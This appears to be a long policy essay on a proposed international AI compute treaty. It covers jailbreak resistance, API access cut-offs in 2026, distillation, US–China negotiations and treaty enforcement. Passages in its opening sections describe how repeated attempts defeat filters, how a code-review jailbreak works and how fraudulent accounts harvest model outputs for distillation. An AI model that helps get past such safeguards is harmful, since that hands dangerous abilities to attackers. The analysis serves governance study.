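### Do the limits hold?

A safe API also has to keep users within its limits. Before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. But the company expects someone eventually will, and suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly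 resistant to jailbreaks.

A good filter is much weaker against repeated attempts. If it stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get round it, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The host's best defence is to notice the failed attempts and close the account, so user checks and stored records matter as much as the filter.

Some requests are dangerous only when the person making them intends harm. A few days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of a possible jailbreak. As far as Anthropic could tell, it consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. People who protect computer systems make such requests every day, but an attacker could use the answers to break in. A filter that blocked all these requests would make the model far less useful to defenders.

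It is also hard to tell which abilities are new enough to restrict. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a software flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The small models may not have been as capable, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it first. But the result suggests that regulators could easily end up restricting an ability that attackers already had.

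A very strict standard would keep every modern model off the API. Anthropic argues that if governments withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new one.

Limits on who may use a model also become less effective as ordinary models improve. Anthropic restricted the full abilities of Mythos 5.1 to approved users. That model scored 61.7% on one of the company's cybersecurity tests, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 was also slightly better at rediscovering known software flaws and at designing proteins. Only filters then kept ordinary users from abilities that Anthropic had recently reserved for approved users. A compute cap would slow this by holding back the next generation of models.

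Users can also get better results from a model after its release by giving it tools or paying for more attempts. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 500 attempts of 100,000 tokens would cost about $2,000. A usage cap could prevent this many attempts, but it would also stop legitimate customers from running large projects, and a user could spread the attempts over many accounts. Whoever sets the safe limit would therefore have to test what a model can do with tools and a large budget, not just how it answers one question.

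### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training another model on the first one's answers, is a more serious problem because the host cannot take back what the user has learned. Distillation can also take very little computing power. In January 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions trained an open-weight model on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from about 27% to 50%. It used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and exactly the number of H100s that anyone could keep unregistered under the draft.

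The experiment needed only 1,000 answers because the open-weight model already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the solutions taught it to reason at greater length. Reproducing a frontier model's wider range of abilities takes far more data, but companies appear to be collecting it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account. Many honest customers use more than that, so a usage cap strict enough to stop the copying would have made the service much less valuable.

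Hosts can make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning and returning only a summary or the final answer. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 could also redirect requests to an older model if they looked like distillation. Neither measure prevents copying, because developers can still train a model on any answer good enough to be useful.

The danger from jailbreaks and copying depends on what the model behind the API can do. If the model could not help with a serious attack, a jailbreak would unlock little, and a copy would be about as safe as the original until someone trained it further. If the host relied on filters instead, a jailbreak could give users abilities that the host considered too dangerous to offer. Limiting the model itself, as the letter proposes, would be safer for a treaty, but countries would find a weaker model less attractive.

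### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

In 2026 governments saw what it was like to depend on a foreign host. In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of partners so they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. The company believed at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a public version with filters (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

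American agencies were among the early users, and Britain was one of the few other countries that could run tests. The EU's institutions openly demanded access, and in early June negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos 5.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. According to 9to5Mac, an official later told Axios that the government had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos.

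In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 returned for general use on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

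After Fable 5 returned, it was still unclear who would control access in future. By mid-July the White House was choosing which organisations could use the newest models early, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though an official denied that it approved private companies' releases. In late September the White House asked companies to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, arguing that the United States should test American models first. Anthropic then restricted the institute's work on Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

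The White House had reversed the request by 11 October. Two days later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published the rules it was using, so it was unclear whether those rules barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about 5% of a year. In the invented example, an outage of that length alone would still leave access well worth having. Other governments worried that a longer cut-off might come during a crisis. They also could not lower the risk by behaving well. The countries that lost access in June had not broken any agreement, and the reason for the order had nothing to do with them.

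### Did governments respond by building their own?

As the example predicts, many politicians concluded that they could not rely on AI access controlled by another country. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, described the "kill switch" as no longer hypothetical. Indian technology leaders called the order a wake-up call, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026).

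In July the EU offered €10 billion towards its seven planned AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Europe's efforts to depend less on foreign suppliers had become more urgent because leaders feared the suppliers could use that dependence against them. On 2 December Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the joint European laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

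However, the European Commission had announced the gigafactories in early 2025, and its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) opened the EU's frontier-model competition in February 2026. The laboratory was originally due to launch that March. The June order therefore did not start these projects. It probably made them easier to defend and fund, but nobody can tell how much money they would have received without it.

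Europe's plans in 2025 also raise doubt about whether safe APIs would reduce racing. European companies and governments could buy access to nearly all the leading American models that year, but Europe still planned its own. It wanted jobs, tax revenue and political independence, which no API can provide. Reliable access might have reduced Europe's spending, but it probably would not have stopped the projects.

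Projects of this size add less to the race than their number suggests, because even the new laboratory's starting budget is much smaller than what a leading American company spends on computing. The laboratory is therefore more likely to provide a fallback if foreign access is cut off than to overtake the leaders. A treaty could allow such fallbacks below the compute cap, and a country that had one might feel safer relying on a foreign API for its other AI needs.

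Some responses had little to do with building. Austria's digital minister suggested attracting Anthropic to Europe, The Decoder reports. That would put the company under European law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain prepared to call for international regulation of AI after the dispute over its testing institute. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should race at all if its models were only a few percentage points behind. She recommended smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

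### Open-weight models as a substitute

A country that loses access to an API can run an open-weight model instead. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. The German Marshall Fund says the strongest Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and describes them as a supply that American export controls cannot reach.

Free open-weight models weaken the API as a reward for joining the treaty. Suppose that, in the invented example, such a model provides benefits worth 50. A state outside the treaty can get those benefits without promising anything, so even perfectly reliable API access, worth 70, adds only 20.

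But the same free model makes an API less risky to rely on. If the state can fall back on it, access with a 30% chance of a cut-off is worth

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64

which is more than the 60 from building. Open-weight models therefore give states less reason to join a treaty for its API, but they also give them less reason to build a frontier model of their own. Much of the damage from a cut-off would remain, since companies would still have to switch models at short notice and find the chips to run them.

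The drafts differ in what an API could offer beyond these free models. Because Miotti's treaty bans even existing models above its cap, its API could legally provide only models trained with less compute than the open-weight gpt-oss-120B. States that joined would give up a better model they already had for access to a worse one, at least until methods improved.

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so companies could keep offering closed models that are better than any free one. That advantage could last for years, because the cap would also stop open-weight developers from training larger models. There would therefore be valuable models to share from the treaty's first day. The risk is that some of these models might already have abilities that a cautious regulator would not have allowed.

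### The nuclear bargain

States have made a similar exchange before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and parties that could help them promised to do so. Miotti's treaty borrows some of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's principles.

India, which never joined, shows what can go wrong when suppliers rely on promises. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised both countries to use them only for peaceful purposes. Indian scientists then extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and in May 1974 exploded a nuclear device, which India called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries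 formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules.

An API would give the supplier much more control than Canada had. Canada could not take back a reactor on Indian soil, but the host of an AI model can cut off access at any time. The closest equivalent to the reactor's plutonium is the answers a user has saved, which can be used to train another model through distillation. The host can limit how quickly users collect answers, but can't take back those already saved.

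The supplier's control also makes the buyer less secure. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the US Congress passed stricter export rules, and the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station despite a 30-year agreement. France took over in 1982. In the 1970s, Iran lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a French-led company that enriched uranium, and expected a share of the fuel. It received none after its 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials have since used this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They may have had other motives, but many Iranians accepted the argument.

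Political scientists disagree about whether peaceful nuclear assistance reduces the spread of nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, because the assistance gave them useful skills and materials. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann's warning may apply less strongly to an API, because people learn less about building models from using one than engineers learn about nuclear technology from working with a reactor. Miller's finding supports offering API access if states come to depend on it and so have more to lose, but European leaders were trying to escape dependence in 2026.

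### What a dependable offer would require

The clauses on sharing benefits are much vaguer than the limits they are meant to balance. Article VII of Miotti's treaty is a single sentence, in which states promise to work in good faith towards measures that would distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It sets no minimum service or deadline and doesn't require anyone to provide a model. The treaty is more concrete about stopping access than about providing it, since it has states regularly test emergency plans such as withdrawing API access.

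The MIRI team would offer computing power as well as finished models. In a discussion of countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI proposes that members could use the coalition's monitored data centres for socially beneficial AI, and that richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. This is a better offer than an API alone, because a country could adapt models to its own language and needs, or train small ones. But the chips would remain in other countries' data centres, and the data centres' owners could still refuse access.

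Nuclear suppliers have tried to solve this problem with a reserve. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states whose normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI treaty could provide a similar backup by having hosts in at least two rival countries run the same approved model. If the United States cut a country off, China could continue to serve it, and vice versa. More copies would mean more opportunities for theft, but thieves would gain less from a model already approved as safe enough for everyone to use.

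The treaty would also have to say when a host may withdraw access. If a host could do so only after a finding by the compliance commission, states that followed the rules would know their access was secure, and the threat of losing it would give them another reason to comply. In June, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts, a standard that would also suit a treaty.

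Emergencies would still require an exception, because a host that discovered a dangerous flaw could not wait for a vote. A government could abuse that exception to put pressure on another country. To guard against this, the treaty could make every emergency shutdown apply to the host country's own users, including its government, until the commission had reviewed it. In June 2026 everyone lost access to Mythos at first, but American companies and agencies got it back before anyone else. Under this rule, the US government would have gone without the model for as long as its allies did.

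## Would the leading states join, and would the treaty survive those that stayed out?

The treaty can't work without the United States and China, whose companies train most of the leading models. Whether the two governments would join depends largely on what each thinks will happen if nobody stops.

### How fear of catastrophe changes the choice

In an invented example, two rival countries must each decide whether to stop or race. If both stop, they keep using the AI they have, which is worth 50 to each. A country that races alone gains a lead worth 100 and leaves its rival with 10. If both race, neither gets far ahead and each gets 40.

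Now add a chance p that racing, by one country or both, ends in a catastrophe that costs each of them 400. Racing alone is then worth

100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p = 100 − 500p

The other outcomes that involve racing change in the same way. Here are one country's payoffs with no risk and with a 20% risk:

| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | If the rival stops | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
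| 0 | Stop | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | Race | 100 | 40 |
| 20% | Stop | 50 | −72 |
| 20% | Race | 0 | −48 |

With no risk, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race and get 40 each when they could have had 50. Once the risk, p, passes 10%, racing alone is worth less than stopping when the rival stops, and the game becomes an assurance game. At 20%, for example, a country does better to stop if its rival stops. It still races if its rival does, because it faces the danger either way and would rather not fall behind as well.

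The 10% depends on the invented payoffs, but real estimates of the danger are often about that high. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. The respondents were AI researchers, but presidents and their advisers would make the decision.

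A government that believes more strongly in the danger also needs less assurance from inspectors that its rival will stop. In the example, a government that puts the risk at 20% should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 32% likely to stop. One that puts the risk at 12% needs to think its rival is at least 73% likely to stop.

Both governments have to be worried, though. If Washington thought the risk was 5% and Beijing thought it was 20%, Beijing would want to stop but would race because it expected Washington to. A government that believes only its rival's AI is dangerous also stays in the prisoner's dilemma, however frightened it is, because it sees no risk in its own racing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, came close to this view in November 2026, when he argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump,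 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### What the United States would give up

The country that is ahead has more to lose from stopping. If racing alone were worth 200 to the United States and 100 to China, the United States would keep racing until it estimated the risk at more than 25%, while China would be willing to stop at 10%.

The American lead comes partly from having more and better chips. A compute cap would stop American companies from using that advantage to train larger models, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They think it is worth accepting because they expect whoever wins the race to lose control of what they build. Under the MIRI draft, American companies would keep some of their lead for a while, since they could continue running their existing models. The lead would shrink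 as Chinese developers used better methods to match those models without exceeding the cap.

The lead is also short. Scher and colleagues estimate it at around six months. That matters a great deal if the leader can use the time to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage, and can keep control of that AI, but much less otherwise. American officials have acted as though the lead matters. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in other countries' data centres.

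### What China would fear

The Chinese government might suspect that the treaty was meant to keep China in second place. That suspicion would be reasonable for chips, since China has only about 5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count. If the parties stopped making chips, as the MIRI draft allows as a last resort, China would stay near that share and could run far fewer copies of any model than the United States.

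The cap on training compute would hold back the United States first, because its models are larger. Chinese developers have also learned to work with much less compute than the largest American models use. A Chinese negotiator would therefore probably find the cap easier to accept than the controls on chips, and might ask for an end to American export restrictions in return. An American negotiator would see that as a second concession, on top of the cap itself.

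Chinese President Xi Jinping has called for cooperation more readily than Trump has. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi urged their countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle it. But Xi's appeals are weak evidence that China is playing an assurance game, because a country in second place gains from slowing the leader even if it doesn't fear a catastrophe.

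Even if China signed sincerely, its political system might not deliver what the treaty promised. One critic tested *A Narrow Path* against the way China is governed and found four weak points:

- *A Narrow Path* relies on regulators who are independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party, and could come under pressure to overlook a favoured company's training run.
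- Local officials gain from growth and investment, so they might shield a successful AI company from inspectors. When Beijing tried to cut air pollution in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams.
- Chinese companies often lack strong internal oversight. One could train several models below the limit and then merge them into a more capable one.
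- China has more reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips. Once it can make its own, it loses less by leaving.

The critic's proposed remedies work within the Chinese system. China's civil nuclear industry has no truly independent regulator either, but competent state bodies and international inspections have given it a good record. A treaty could offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let inspectors see what was happening. Party committees already sit inside technology companies and could help enforce the rules if Beijing wanted them to.

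The first two objections count more against *A Narrow Path*, which leaves much of the enforcement to national regulators, than against the MIRI draft, which would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres. Both objections also apply to some extent in the United States, where the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. The critic thinks the United States and its AI companies may be the bigger obstacle at present. The fourth objection is the most serious because inspections cannot fix it. China would need reasons to stay in the treaty even after it could make its own chips.

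### Middle powers and companies

Other countries would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the leaders would, but they have little chance of winning the race. If racing alone were worth only 60 to a country in the example, it would prefer to stop once the risk passed about 2%. Many middle powers should therefore want the two leaders to stop. They might not share the cost, though, since the treaty would make them safer even if they stayed out. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate most, because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have fewer spies and analysts.

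A few middle powers have bargaining strength. The Netherlands could stop exports of ASML's machines, and South Korea could stop exports of memory chips. Both would lose business under a treaty that slowed chip production and would want a say in the rules. Scher and colleagues would allow their two-member council to admit states with this kind of leverage.

A cap would wipe out much of the return on the data centres AI companies are building, but it would also protect each company from being overtaken. MIRI worries most about companies in countries that stay out. They could undercut competitors that had to pay for safety and monitoring, and would keep the profits from a dangerous model while everyone shared the damage. Companies in countries considering the treaty would expect this and press their governments not to join.

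### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Official contact between the United States and China increased greatly in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. After the May visit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

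The most concrete result came from the September meeting, where the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements, which match almost word for word except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so an American promise about it does not necessarily refer to AI that far exceeds human ability. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

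In November Bessent still hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. In 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

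These agreements would be useful first steps towards a treaty, but none limits what anyone may train. Bessent also said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding, so he saw no conflict between agreeing on some rules and continuing to compete.

The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can impose a compute cap.

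Britain has made the most active attempt at a wider agreement. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the UN General Assembly Britain's help as an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global standards for frontier AI. Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

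Burnham set out more of the plan on 30 November. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

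The third guardrail resembles a weak version of the compliance commission. The compact has no equivalent of the compute cap, which may improve its chances, since the United States and China are both in the G20. Burnham read a parliamentary committee a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The institute found evidence that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

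The 2025 petition for international red lines set a deadline of the end of 2026. By early December governments had not agreed on any red lines, and Britain's compact could not come before 2027. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) had urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot".

The public is more worried about AI than one would guess from the negotiations. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. That should make it easier for a president to support a treaty, but people who want slower progress may not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

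### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November, the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that companies must keep building smarter AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason for the limits, which is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they think every leading company should make the same commitment.

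Altman and Brockman propose that the limits should change over time and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before passing each new level of capability. Their approach is conditional, like the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend. The open letter's compute cap would fall over time to hold AI's abilities where they are, whereas OpenAI's limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

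The essay gives no figure for the first limit and does not say who would enforce it. OpenAI's leaders were more specific in 2023. Their *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that an international body like the IAEA should inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the new proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

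That is a little harsh, because the essay does refer to a way of measuring progress. The measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. It comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

If the loss falls from 2 to 1.8, for example, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.

A minimum perplexity would have one large advantage over a compute cap. Better training methods would show up in the score, so the parties would not have to keep revising the limit to account for them. But a developer could deliberately make a model score badly, and perplexity would miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from extra time to think. Inspectors also could not measure it until training had begun.

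Anthropic went further the same day by committing to delays. Its head, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said the company was postponing pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic can bear such short delays alone, so they are weak evidence of what it would accept under a treaty. But the statements make it harder for either company to publicly oppose all limits.

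### Holding the treaty together without everyone

Even if the United States and China joined, other countries could stay out. MIRI argues that the treaty could survive this, because its members would control nearly everything an outsider needs to train a frontier model. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them, and would monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent computing power from a member's cloud company.

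If members cut off the supply of chips, outsiders would have only the chips they already had. A country with 1,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but matching a large 2025 model, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, would take it nearly eight years with the same methods. The cutoff would therefore do more to stop an outsider from overtaking the members than to stop it from exceeding the cap.

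MIRI expects the outsiders' stock of chips to shrink as the chips wear out. The decline would be slow if a tenth failed each year, since 59% would still work after five years. Better methods could make up for the losses much sooner, but MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the members' whole advantage. That is plausible because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The risk of such a country catching up would grow if experienced researchers moved there.

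The treaty's research ban would apply to members' citizens wherever they went, and those who moved abroad to evade it could be arrested. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile countries, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research. Payment may work better than threats, because so few people are critical to leading models that a government could afford to hire them all.

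To make joining worthwhile, the members could also offer security guarantees, in addition to access to AI and monitored computing power. Countries that stayed out would face bans on the AI services they sold, limits on raw materials for their chip industry, and sanctions. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members could sabotage the project or destroy its hardware. The treaty could not authorise this, because it would not bind an outsider.

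Trade pressure has worked before. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling to them. It also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. But chemical companies had found good substitutes for CFCs, so joining cost most countries fairly little. A country that hoped for great wealth or power from superintelligence would have no similar substitute for it.

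The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. MIRI wants at least as many states to join as have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this, but MIRI believes a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. By MIRI's reasoning, the same level of membership would be enough only if chip controls worked much better than nuclear controls have.

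China is the weak point of the strategy. MIRI counts on China joining, and thinks no country outside the treaty could make state-of-the-art chips without the members' help. If China stayed out, the members would face a large chip industry that they did not control. American export controls may already be building up that industry. They slow China down now, but they also give it a reason to become independent of the suppliers that a treaty would later rely on. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Smuggling also weakens the controls.

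### Joining in stages

A government that distrusts its rival is unlikely to accept the whole treaty at once. MIRI recommends that states first share information, build confidence and develop ways to verify each other's promises, and only then take on binding limits. The incident channel and Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would fit the early stages.

Small steps let each side learn about the other without risking much. They can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if the countries keep meeting, because a country that cheats loses its rival's future cooperation. With the payoffs in the example and no risk of catastrophe, a country does better to keep choosing to stop as long as it values next year at least five-sixths as much as this year. This reasoning fails if a country expects one secret project to give it a permanent advantage, since it would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Small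 steps could therefore build enough trust for inspections, but the final step would still depend on fear of the outcome or a high chance of catching cheats.

MIRI warns that a treaty becomes harder to enforce every year as chips and methods improve, so a long period of confidence-building would be risky. It would be safer to agree on some limits early, even loose ones, and develop verification alongside them.

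The parties must also decide when the treaty takes effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did so in 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France joined only in 1992. A compute treaty could not start without China, because the United States would be capping its own companies while its main rival carried on. The negotiators should therefore make the treaty's start depend on ratification by both countries, but by very few others, because any required state could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later nine of them still have not.

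Ratification would be hard in the United States, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could avoid the Senate by using an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris climate agreement, but the next president could easily drop it. Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris agreement twice. A Chinese government would have good reason to doubt an American promise that might last only until the next election.

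### Leaving

States can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must help the others neutralise its large AI chip clusters. MIRI treats this as essential because members would own most of the world's AI hardware. A state that raced for superintelligence after leaving would still face sanctions, sabotage and possibly force.

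The long notice period would help most if a government left for reasons other than racing ahead in AI, such as cost or a dispute over inspections. A government that wanted to race would not want to give up its chips first. It could expel the inspectors on the day it gave notice and exceed the compute cap within days.

On-chip controls could eventually make leaving the treaty much harder. If every large group of chips needed a licence that both the United States and China had to renew each week, a country that left would see its chips stop working within days. Each government could also switch off the other's AI at any time, including during a war, so neither is likely to accept the arrangement without some safeguards against abuse.

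## Could the parts be adopted separately, or would another design do better?

Governments may accept some of the letter's four parts and refuse the rest. The MIRI team also thinks that separate agreements might in practice cover different aspects of its own annotated treaty, which is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Each part by itself

Without a compute cap, a joint laboratory that only tested other people's models would still be useful, however fast AI developed, as long as governments made companies give it access. A laboratory that built frontier models could hardly afford to do so without the cap, and would add another competitor to the race. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare an international monopoly on advanced AI with regimes based on non-proliferation and on verification, and think it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. A monopoly needs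 a cap by definition, because someone has to stop everyone else from building.

**A cap without APIs.** The cap would restrict training just as much without the APIs. Companies would still sell access to their models, so most countries would lose only the guarantee that nobody could cut off their access. But that guarantee matters for recruiting members. Scholefield and colleagues consider three incentives for joining, and find sharing AI's benefits and offering trade more promising than joint research. On that view, negotiators who had to drop one part to save the cap should drop the laboratory before the APIs.

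One option is a commission that only collects declarations. Nobody would have to stop training AI models, and a government could lie to the commission, as Iraq did to the IAEA. But declarations would give inspectors something to check later. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs audited reports of how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could make the two countries willing to make a wider range of promises.

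Companies already sell API access because it is profitable. An agreement that covered access but did not cap compute could make the supply more dependable, but the host would keep building stronger models and could reserve the newest for itself. A country that feared falling behind would still have the same reason to build its own.

Of the four parts, the cap depends most on the others, especially the commission. The lower the cap, the more it needs the commission. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles without any inspectors, because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might just work without inspectors too, since a training run that large needs a data centre that is hard to hide, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not.

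Governments could therefore begin with declarations, a testing laboratory and guaranteed access, each of which would do some good even without a compute cap. But none of these would slow the race, and governments might stop there because the other parts would require the leading states to give up more.

### Audits instead of a fixed limit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, uses compute only to decide which models need examining. It would work like this:

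1. National AI safety institutes set a compute threshold, revise it when necessary, and may add other measures.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much compute they use.
3. A developer above the threshold undergoes audits of its security and management, which accredited private firms could carry out.
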